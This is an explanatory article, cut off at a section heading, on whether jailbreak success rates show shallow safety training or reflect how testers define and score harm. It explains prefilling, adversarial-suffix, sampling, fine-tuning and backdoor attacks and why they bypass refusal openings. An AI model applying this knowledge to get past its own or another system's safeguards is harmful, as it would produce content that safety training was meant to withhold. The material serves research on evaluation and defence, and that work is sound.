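# Do jailbreak success rates show that AI safety training is shallow, or how harm is defined and scored?

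## What an attack success rate is and what people infer from it

A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that makes a safety-trained language model answer a request it would normally refuse. Testers measure how well a model resists jailbreaks by attacking it on a fixed list of harmful requests and reporting the attack success rate (ASR), the share of those requests on which they score the attack as successful. Academic papers, company blogs and government evaluations all use the figure. It can come close to 100% even for a model that refuses every harmful request when asked directly. Some researchers take such figures as evidence that safety training changes a model's behaviour only superficially. Others think the ASR depends so heavily on the tester's choices that it shows much less about the model than it seems to.

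### From base model to refusal

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a chat model. In pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text through a neural network until it has picked up the patterns in that text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, and a plausible continuation of a harmful question is often an answer. In post-training, developers refine the base model with example responses and with a procedure that rewards outputs people rate highly and penalises outputs they rate poorly. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely.

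Safety training has a large effect on undisguised harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and safety-trained versions of two openly downloadable models. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful output on 68.6% of them and the trained version on none. For Gemma-7B the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. They call this share the harmfulness rate in tests without an attack, and use the term ASR only for tests with one.

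Refusals are fairly uniform. In the same tests, the trained Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. This uniformity made refusals easy to count by machine, and it later became a clue in the argument about how deep safety training goes.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early definition of a jailbreak attack. The attacker takes a request that the model has learned to refuse, submits a modified version, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to the original request. Other manipulations leave the request unchanged and alter the conditions under which the model generates its response. Success rates for a bare model and for a product such as ChatGPT measure different things, because the product adds other components, which can include filters on inputs and outputs.

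### The formula and its four inputs

For a set of $n$ harmful requests,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the tester counts request $i$ as a success and 0 if not. Four inputs determine the $s_i$. The prompt set is the fixed list of requests. The success criterion is the rule stating what a response must contain to count. The judge is the person or program that applies the rule to each response. The number of attempts is how many responses the attacker may collect for one request before the tester records a failure.

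Suppose a developer trains a model never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A tester picks 50 novels, tries one jailbreak on each, and reads the 50 responses. Twenty name the murderer, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 20/50, or 40%.

The rate can also change when the model stays the same and only the test changes. If eight of the 30 remaining responses neither refuse nor name anyone, a judge that counts every non-refusal as a success reports 28/50, or 56%. If ten of the novels print the murderer's name on the back cover, and all ten are among the 20 successes, excluding them because the name was never a secret gives 10/40, or 25%. The tester could also collect three responses per novel, 150 in all. If 60 of those name the murderer, two each for 30 of the novels, the average over responses is still 40%, but 30 of the 50 novels have at least one spoiler, which gives 60%. *CASCADE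 Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists both ways of counting attempts, the average and the any-of-N version, as current forms of the ASR.

Best-of-K scoring is easy to misread. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" suggests a fraction of attacks, but researchers usually report a fraction of goals (the original requests). Because a goal counts as achieved if any of its K attempts succeeds, a model can refuse most of the time and still have a 100% attack success rate.

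Chance also adds some uncertainty. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true rate between about 42% and 58%, at the 95% confidence level. By the same method, 20 successes on 50 requests give a range of roughly 26% to 55%.

### Three kinds of judge

People can act as judges, but they are slow, and most published rates come from one of three automatic methods.

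Keyword matching is the simplest way to score a jailbreak attempt. A program searches the response for a list of typical refusal phrases and records a success if it finds none. It does not check whether the response is related to the request.

A trained classifier is a model fitted to examples that people have labelled. It gives each new response a risk score, and the tester counts every response above a chosen cut-off, often 0.5, as a successful attack.

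The remaining method gives a general-purpose language model the request, the response and written scoring instructions. In StrongREJECT, a set of instructions from 2024, the judge model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero. Any other response is scored by adding the two ratings, subtracting 2 and dividing the result by 8. If a score must exceed 0.5 to pass, ratings of 4 and 3 are enough, since they give 0.625, but two ratings of 3 are not, since they give exactly 0.5.

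In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used all three methods to score eight attacks, with 50 requests and three small open models. In the most striking case, an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, keyword matching counted 144 successes out of 150, the classifier counted 94, and a language model given the StrongREJECT instructions counted 4. The disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong, but Nguyen and colleagues read the responses chosen for one of the models and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English, so keyword matching had overcounted.

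The three methods do not run from lenient to strict. For an attack that wraps the request in a fictional scenario, the classifier counted no successes and the instructed language model counted 56 out of 150.

### The benchmarks of 2023 and 2024

The habit of reporting a single percentage comes largely from AdvBench, a prompt set released in July 2023. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote its 500 harmful instructions for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They counted an attack as successful if the model made "a reasonable attempt" to carry out an instruction, and noted that deciding this might take human judgement. They declined to argue about what a model should be allowed to produce, and relied on the fact that most safety-trained models already refused such requests. Later researchers reused the requests along with a judge that matched strings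 of text. String matching is a poor test of whether a model made "a reasonable attempt", as the rambling answers in the detective example show.

In February 2024, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported at least nine evaluation setups in earlier papers, with little overlap. Nobody had standardised how long a response testers let the model generate, and this setting alone could change a keyword-based ASR by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed that length and supplied a classifier as a common judge. Its 510 harmful behaviours drew on the usage policies of four AI companies, and the first round of tests covered 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences.

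*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) followed within months. It pairs each of 100 harmful behaviours, a little under half of them from existing sets, with a harmless request on the same topic. Without these pairs, a model could easily get a low ASR by over-refusing, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The paper also compares six judges with the majority view of three experts on 300 responses. String matching agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, the HarmBench classifier 78.3%, and Llama-3-70B with written instructions 90.7%.

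The shared benchmarks did not settle the matter. AdvBench is still in use, and Nguyen and colleagues took their 50 requests from it in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes attack success rates as falling but still relatively high.

### Existence, comparison and cause

People use an ASR to support claims of quite different strength. The most modest is that a particular model can be made to give a particular kind of harmful answer. A single genuine example, which a person can read and check, proves this, so a rate is hardly necessary. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of testing an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism.

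In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published results for several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models. That gap is too large to be sampling noise. But it shows that DeepSeek's model is less safe only if the requests, the scoring criterion and the number of attempts match, and the judge makes errors at similar rates for both sets of models. Two judges differed by 93 points on the translation attack, so we shouldn't assume that judge error is small. The same models might also rank differently under another jailbreak.

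The most ambitious claim is about cause, and people often make it in the same sentence as the others. In 2025 Cisco ran an automatic attack on DeepSeek's R1 model with 50 HarmBench requests and reported an ASR of 100%. SecurityWeek reported 26% for OpenAI's o1, and the testers suggested that DeepSeek's cheaper training methods might have compromised its safety mechanisms. The claim that R1 can be jailbroken looks solid, since people as well as programs checked the jailbreaks. The comparison with o1 is reasonable evidence about that one attack. The claim about training is a guess, because the two models differ in far more than the cost of training and the test did not isolate any of those differences.

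More recently, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI. The model blocked every harmful request when they asked directly, but three simple attacks had success rates of 98% to 100%. They called the safeguards highly brittle, which seems a fair description of the model's behaviour. Showing that the safety training was shallow would take a different kind of evidence, although it is an easy inference to draw from these results.

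### Two readings and a third possibility

People who infer from high attack success rates that safety training is shallow have a specific mechanism in mind. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training changes the model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a response (a token is a word or piece of a word), just enough to start a refusal. If they are right, a model behaves much like the base model once an attack gets it past those tokens, so we should expect high success rates. By October 2026 the idea was common enough that *ShallowDefend* (2026) stated in passing that safety alignment in current models "is known to be shallow".

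The measurement reading starts from the four inputs and holds that a high rate may reflect harmless requests, empty answers or many retries, so nobody should draw conclusions about training from it before ruling those out. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons are between unlike quantities or rely on judges and prompt sets that do not capture harm. Beyer and colleagues add that small test sets and undocumented settings make much of the evidence too noisy to use.

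Many of the failures may also be real but have some other cause. Wei and colleagues proposed two such causes in 2023. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can set the two goals against each other. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Languages rare in the training data are a plausible example, since researchers have found chatbots more likely to act harmfully in them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes up the same hypothesis by combining attacks that a model resists individually.

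None of this depends on safety training affecting only the first few tokens of a response. As a remedy, Qi and colleagues would train a model to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening, while Wei and colleagues want safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, which mostly means covering the inputs that safety training has missed.

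## The case that jailbreaks expose shallow safety training

The fullest argument that safety training is shallow is still the paper by Qi and colleagues, released in 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They studied Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma because they thought these models' safety training was closest to that of the leading commercial systems. Both models belong to an early generation of chatbots, so the argument that today's models have shallow safety training has to rest partly on later work.

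Qi and colleagues contrast shallow safety alignment, which hardly reaches past the first few tokens, with deep safety alignment, which lets a model recover and refuse even after its response has started harmfully. Depth here means position in the response, not layers of the neural network. They acknowledge that people also use the word in other ways, for instance to describe how well safety survives later training.

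### How a refusal can be one token deep

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the request and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. For a harmful request $x$ and a harmful response $h$ with first token $h_1$,

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_{>1}$ is everything after the first token. Qi and colleagues consider the limiting case in which training sets the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never produces this response of its own accord. But if anything puts the first token in place, the rest follows with certainty.

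In the earlier example of a model trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel, suppose for simplicity that a spoiler always begins "The murderer is". The base model opens that way 60% of the time and names the culprit in 90% of those cases, so it spoils 54% of the novels. One developer trains the model to open that way only 1% of the time. Another leaves the opening rate at 60% but trains the model to back out afterward, so that it names the culprit in only 1.5% of those cases. Both models now spoil 0.9% of the novels, and a tester who only asks directly can't tell them apart. A tester who can force the opening will get a spoiler from the first developer's model 90% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the second's.

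The argument from jailbreaks to shallow training has four premises:

1. The opening of a response largely settles whether the rest is harmful, in a base model as well as in a safety-trained one.
2. Safety training changes the output probabilities mainly in that opening.
3. Many jailbreaks work by getting the model past a refusal opening or by making a different opening likely.
4. The same jailbreaks succeed much less often against a model whose training reaches further into the response.

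If all four premises are true, these attacks succeed so often largely because of where in the response the training took effect. The premise about deeper training matters most, because without it the other three describe only a correlation. It is also the hardest to establish, because testing it requires changing the training and attacking the model again.

### Refusal openings and KL divergence

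The trained Gemma's openings were as uniform as Llama's, with 96.7% beginning "I am unable". To test how much such a phrase matters, Qi and colleagues started the base models' responses with a refusal and let the models continue. The most effective of five openings, "I apologize, but I cannot", cut the harmfulness rate from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma. With those five words, base Gemma was about as safe as the trained Gemma without a supplied opening. The least effective opening still cut the rates to 16.4% and 14.1%.

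The likely reason is that in ordinary text, someone who begins by refusing seldom goes on to comply, and a base model learns this pattern before any safety training. A developer could make a base model look safe by teaching it little more than a few opening words. This shows that a shortcut exists, but not that Meta's or Google's training relied on it.

For that, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $P$ gives the trained model's probabilities for the next token and $Q$ gives the base model's, then

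$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as they part. Imagine a vocabulary of two tokens. If the trained model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% and the base model gives 10% and 90%, the divergence (in natural logarithms) is about 1.76. If the trained model gives 55% and 45% and the base model 50% each, it is about 0.005.

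To compare the models, Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate harmful answers to the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, their usual prompt set. At each position, they gave both models the request and the harmful answer up to that point, and calculated how much the models' predictions for the next token differed. In both families the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 at later positions.

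Measuring the divergence between the two models' probabilities doesn't require judging whether a response was harmful enough to count, so complaints about keyword matching or lenient classifiers don't apply to it. In the base-model experiment, however, GPT-4 judged harm by rating each response from 1 to 5, and Qi and colleagues counted only the 5s.

The KL curve also has a weakness, because it reflects differences in tone and format between a chat model and its base model as well as differences in safety. Qi and colleagues cite earlier research in which the gap between base and chat models also shrank over the course of a response, in contexts unrelated to safety. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that Llama's base model still favoured over the trained one, and found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. The curve does support the second premise, since post-training as a whole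 leaves the later part of a harmful answer much closer to what the base model would write. But an early peak seems to be a general feature of post-training, so we shouldn't attribute all of it to refusal behaviour.

### Attacks that bypass the opening

In a prefilling attack, the attacker bypasses the refusal opening directly by writing the start of the model's response, which the model then continues. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and in 2024 Anthropic offered prefilling to Claude users to steer its answers. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the trained Llama with the start of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty.

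The rate levels off at 57%. Some of the remaining 43% could be partly compliant answers, since only the top harm score counts as a success, and a base model doesn't always comply either. Still, the trained Llama is probably not as bad as the limiting case.

Qi and colleagues explain two other attacks in the same way. In an adversarial suffix attack, a program searches for a string of characters to add to the request, usually one that makes the model begin with a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is". Targeting the opening is enough because a model that has started to comply will usually continue. The other attack samples many responses under different randomness settings. If only a short run of refusal tokens prevents a harmful answer, one of the responses will eventually omit those tokens.

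Qi and colleagues also looked at fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the finished model further on their own examples. When they trained Llama on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The training error was largest on the first few tokens of each answer, and the model's probabilities also changed most on those tokens.

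Harmless data had a milder effect of the same kind. Fine-tuning on a summarisation task raised the ASR to 22.1% within ten updates, and several hundred more raised it only to 25.5%. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that the chat model had become very confident in openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!". Because the new examples went straight to the answer, they suggest, training strongly corrected the model's opening tokens and also disrupted refusals, which begin in the same place. This explanation fits the early rise in the ASR.

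The speed with which fine-tuning undoes safety training is, on its own, weak evidence that the training is shallow. Six updates on harmful answers might also undo a deep change if the base model's old behaviour is easy to recover. The interventions by Qi and colleagues are stronger evidence.

### Training a model to recover

For their main intervention, Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained Llama to give the refusal after the start of the harmful answer. Half the time they included none of the harmful answer, which makes an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise they included a random number of its tokens, up to 100. In the latter case, the text breaks off in the middle of a harmful instruction and continues with "I cannot fulfill your request", which a human writer of training examples would be unlikely to produce. To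 keep the model useful, they mixed in harmless requests paired with the model's original answers.

After this training, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher at later positions, as intended. Attack success rates also fell.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Prompt set | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
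| Adversarial suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | HEx-PHI | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The model became only slightly less useful. An automatic comparison preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model on 49.5% of ordinary instructions, down from 51.8%.

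The prefilling results are the most dramatic but perhaps the least surprising, because the training covered almost exactly this situation. The suffix attack is a better test, since no such strings appeared in the training. Its ASR on HEx-PHI halved to 18.4%, which suggests that shallowness explains much of the attack's success but not all of it. Bach and colleagues later applied the same recovery training to Llama-2, and the success rate of suffix attacks fell from 51.0% to 1.6%. However, the starting figure had a standard deviation of 42.9 points, so the size of that improvement is very uncertain.

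Unlike the KL curve, these numbers depend on a judge. The same GPT-4 judge scored both versions of the model, so a constant error would mostly cancel out. But recovery training produces responses that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and these will rarely be scored a 5. If partial answers received credit, the measured drop would probably be smaller. The baseline is also the original model, so part of the gain could come simply from more safety training. Qi and colleagues had no access to Meta's training data, so they could only add recovery examples to a finished model. They describe this as suboptimal, so training with such examples from the start might work better.

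Fine-tuning on harmful examples still made the recovery-trained model answer harmfully more than half the time (last row of the table). A backdoor attack, which teaches the model to answer harmfully only when a secret phrase is present, succeeded in 80.0% of cases, down from 90.9%. Accidental damage from harmless data was much easier to prevent, with an ASR of 2.1% after the summarisation task instead of 23.4%.

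Qi and colleagues then changed the fine-tuning procedure to protect the opening of the response, strongly penalising shifts in the probabilities of the first five tokens and only weakly penalising later shifts. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the original Llama's attack success rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. With the weak penalty on every token, the rate was still 86.2%. A strong penalty on every token kept the model safe but left it barely able to learn a new task. Its accuracy on school mathematics after fine-tuning was 2.1%, against 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. The difference between protecting five tokens and protecting none is good evidence that those tokens matter a great deal for refusals. The method also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, and without that step the attack success rate was 29.1% rather than 4.6%.

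### Why training might stop at the first tokens

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the usual training methods, which do nothing specific to extend safe behavior past the start of a response. In supervised training, the model imitates responses written by people, and people don't write examples in which someone starts to give harmful instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces its own responses and a reward system scores them. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it almost never receives a penalty for what it would write after one.

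Bach and colleagues attribute shallow safety training to gradients, the signals used in training to adjust a model's parameters and reduce its errors. They argue that the signal is strong for early tokens and weakens towards the end of a response. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes the signal. Early tokens also influence every prediction that follows, while later tokens affect only their own. Safety training therefore only partly changes the later part of a response, which they call incomplete learning.

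To test whether attackers exploit the part of alignment that training left unfinished, researchers reduced the probability of tokens that the base model still preferred during generation. The success rate of a four-token prefilling attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, so pushing the model away from its base model at every position blocks the attack. This doesn't show that gradient decay left those preferences in place, because almost any cause of shallow alignment would lead to the same result.

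A more mathematical explanation comes from Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*. Let $h_t$ be the harm that one would expect from a complete response, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that the contribution of position $t$ to the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\operatorname{Cov}\left(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

where $y_t$ is the token at that position, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The second term in the covariance is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make $y_t$ more likely. If the expected harm is the same whichever token comes next, the covariance is zero and training learns nothing at that position. In the detective example, once a response has named the murderer, no later sentence can take the spoiler back, so there is no reward for stopping.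 Young calls the point after which nothing can alter the harm the harm horizon.

On this view, shallow alignment is the best possible solution to the problem that developers set, so more data and better optimisation won't help unless the objective changes. If gradient decay were the cause, the same objective could still work with a stronger signal. The two accounts differ less in their practical advice, since Bach and colleagues also add a new penalty to the training. Young's new objective rewards the model for starting to recover at any position, even after a harmful beginning. Beyond the horizon, a reward of strength $\beta$ adds $\beta$ to the log-odds of a recovery token, so if the base model would turn back with a probability of 1%, a reward of 5 raises that to about 60%. Training on recovery examples has a similar effect, which would explain why it worked for Qi and colleagues.

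The proof depends on the assumption that the early tokens determine the harm. An opening such as "Sure, here is" does not determine whether the answer will be accurate enough to help anyone. If the reward depended on useful detail, the horizon would come later in the response. Young also proves a weaker result for cases where the opening determines most of the harm, in which the later signal is small but not zero.

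The training data may also contribute to shallow safety training. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a separate group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), finds that the differences between preferred and rejected responses in preference data often lie in the early tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the pattern to a more general tendency of language models to continue a response as they began it.

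### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that post-training changes little is older than the work on jailbreaks. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when talking to people. To support this, they trained a large base model on only 1,000 selected examples and found that human raters judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

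Safety was a side issue in that experiment. Only 13 of the thousand training examples showed the assistant declining a request in whole or in part. The resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. The training set was large enough to produce a good assistant but clearly had too few examples of refusal to make it refuse reliably.

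Qi and colleagues call their work on shallow safety alignment closely related to the superficial alignment hypothesis. The two ideas fit together, because if post-training leaves the model's knowledge untouched, a jailbreak can still reach the harmful parts of it. But the hypothesis is about how much a model learns in post-training, while shallow safety alignment is about where in a response that learning has an effect. These can vary independently, since a model could learn a very simple rule that applies at every token or a complicated one that applies only at the first.

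The hypothesis has also been hard to define and test. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the early studies showed only that superficial methods can achieve alignment to some degree. Critics have pointed to tasks on which a model keeps improving through extensive post-training, which is hard to reconcile with the model having had the ability beforehand. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute much of this dispute to undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on a task when it has access to the model. If a hard task needs only a short program with that access, the model must already have contained most of what the task requires.

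For some tasks they found that a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one small image, was enough for strong performance. This makes the hypothesis testable and rather plausible for the abilities they studied, which were mathematics, translation and following instructions. They did not study refusal of harmful requests, and they call the models "adapted" rather than "aligned" so that nobody takes the results for a claim about AI safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the wider evidence, concludes that studies of selected models are compatible with superficial changes to refusal behaviour but don't establish that post-training affects only style.

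### Newer models and reasoning models

Prefilling attacks still work on models newer than Llama-2. With longer prefills, Bach and colleagues measured success rates of 23.0% for Llama-2, 90.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, 85.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 96.1% for Qwen-3-8B. The newer models did worse on this test, but they are also more capable and may just be better at completing a harmful answer.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer prefills on a wider range of models. Twenty-five harmful tokens cut refusal rates on AdvBench from almost 100% to below 10%, including for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 needed a longer prefill, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with the recovery training of Qi and colleagues. After 500 harmful tokens, it refused in 47% to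 61% of cases, depending on the prompt set, while the ordinary version refused in about 1% or fewer. Recovery training therefore worked on prefills five times as long as any used in that training, but only about half the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it pushes the failure point deeper without removing it.

The researchers scored these tests by searching the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. A model that produced harmless text without a phrase such as "I cannot" would count as a failure, so the models may have done somewhat better than the percentages suggest.

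Another of their results complicates the idea of a thin layer. Chat models use special markers to structure a conversation, including one that opens the assistant's turn. When Zhang and colleagues inserted that marker again in the middle of a harmful response, many models stopped and refused. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate went back above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state at the marker could also tell harmful responses from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. The models evidently carry information about harm throughout a response, but under normal conditions they act on it mainly at the start. That is still shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense, which concerns output probabilities rather than internal states.

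If safety training is shallow because it comes late and reaches only the opening of a response, developers could try to build safety into pre-training. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on text with a short verdict, safe or unsafe, inserted after each passage. The models learned to write such verdicts into their own responses and to stop after an unsafe one. Both these models and a conventionally trained model of the same size refused direct harmful requests almost perfectly, but the new models did better under prefilling, suffix and fine-tuning attacks. In a smaller artificial setting, prefilling attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time when harmful text was deleted from pre-training, and 7.6% when verdicts were also added to the filtered text. Part of this gain must come from the models checking their responses as they write, and the comparison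 doesn't separate that from the effect of starting early.

Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate thoughts before they answer, which gives them much more text in which to notice that a request is harmful. Researchers have repeated the KL measurement on several of these models, with mixed results. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) finds low or steadily declining divergence in two earlier safety-trained models, STAR-1 and SafeChain, and interprets this as drift back towards the base model as the reasoning gets longer. *DeShortcut-Align* and *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) each present a training method that keeps the divergence high throughout. As a control, *SAVeR$^2$* also measures divergence on general questions, where it stays low, so the sustained change on harmful requests is not just a new writing style.

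However, high divergence late in a response does not prove that a model is safe. Young points out that because all positions share the same parameters, training that targets only the opening can also shift later predictions in ways unrelated to harm. Young recommends measuring the probability that a model turns back from a harmful start, which is a more direct measure of safety.

The reverse inference can fail too, because a safety method may deliberately concentrate its effect in one place. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The trained model's divergence from the untrained version spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, so the reply itself looks almost unchanged. Overwriting the decision still makes the reply safer or less safe, so an attacker who could control that one token would have some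 influence over everything after it.

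## The case that the rate reflects the evaluation as much as the model

Much of the evidence for shallow safety training consists of comparisons between success rates, such as a model's rate before and after recovery training. In a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue that published rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which model is safer or which attack is stronger.

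In an earlier workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) made the broader claim that attack success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The later paper sets out conditions under which researchers can compare them, so readers can check whether a given comparison meets those conditions.

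### Estimates and estimands

The argument starts from a medical analogy. Suppose doctors randomly assign patients to a new treatment or the standard one, and after three years 65% of patients on the new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on the standard one. Nobody can dispute this as a description of the patients in the trial. But to call the new treatment better, the doctors have to infer that other patients would fare similarly and decide that three-year survival is the right measure, given the treatment's side effects and cost.

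Statisticians call the observed 65% an estimate. The estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate, here the share of all such patients who would survive three years on the new treatment. An ASR is also an estimate, and anyone who compares two ASRs to say which model is safer is making a claim about two estimands. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize researchers for seldom stating their estimands. Many researchers go straight from a vague idea such as safety to a prompt set, a judge and a table of percentages.

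To make the estimand explicit, they borrow the idea of a threat model from computer security, where it describes what an attacker wants and can do. Their probabilistic threat model has three parts:

- The true success criterion, $s$, defines exactly which responses count as undesirable.
- The goal distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, specifies the population of harmful requests and how likely each one is.
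- The conditions, $\mathcal{C}$, cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

For an attacker who gets one response per request, the estimand is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(R, P) = 1\right]$$

where $P$ is a request drawn from the goal distribution and $R$ is the response the attacker obtains under the conditions $\mathcal{C}$. An attacker who may collect several responses and keep the best has a different estimand.

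The tester can't observe the true criterion or the whole population of requests, so they use a judge in place of the criterion and a prompt set in place of the population. Take the model trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel. Its developer may care about the novels people ask about, and about whether the reader learns who did it. Suppose a tester uses 50 titles and a program that searches for the murderer's name. The test gives a good estimate only if those titles resemble the ones people ask about and the program recognises a spoiler.

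Small changes to the test conditions can shift the rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one adversarial suffix attack against one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and varied details such as the template that formats the conversation, the model's numerical precision and the characters the attack could use. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the system message, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. They think a researcher could have chosen any of these setups in good faith. Papers often don't describe such choices clearly, so two published rates for the same attack and model may estimate different things without readers noticing.

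### From a vague concept to a number

The threat model applies a framework from political science, where researchers have long had to measure contested concepts such as democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted the framework, which has four levels, to generative AI in *Position*. The background concept is the full range of meanings people give a word such as "safety", and the systematised concept is one explicit definition chosen from that range. The measurement instrument is whatever applies the definition in practice, such as a classifier or instructions for human raters. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

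The main example is text that demeans social groups. A phrase such as "dehumanising or offensive" is too vague to measure. It becomes measurable once someone lists specific patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and decides that the score is the number of times they occur. Until then, it doesn't make sense to ask whether linguists, members of the group or crowdworkers should do the counting.

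In the original framework, the researcher usually has a fixed body of material to measure, but people who test AI systems want to generalise to requests they haven't tried. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) therefore argued that testers must define the context and the metric as carefully as the concept. In the later threat model, the goal distribution defines the context.

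Keeping the conceptual and operational levels apart makes it easier to see what people disagree about. They may dispute whether the definition captures what matters, which is a conceptual question, or accept the definition and dispute whether the instrument applies it correctly, which is an operational one. Wallach and colleagues also favor the separation because policymakers and ordinary users can argue about a written definition but can't easily argue with one that exists only in a judge's code.

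Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a deliberately absurd definition, under which a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A keyword search could apply this definition without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. Better judges can't fix a bad definition, so showing that a judge follows its instructions answers only the operational question of whether the definition was applied correctly. A more realistic concern is that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal, an assumption that researchers increasingly question.

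### Two requirements for comparing rates

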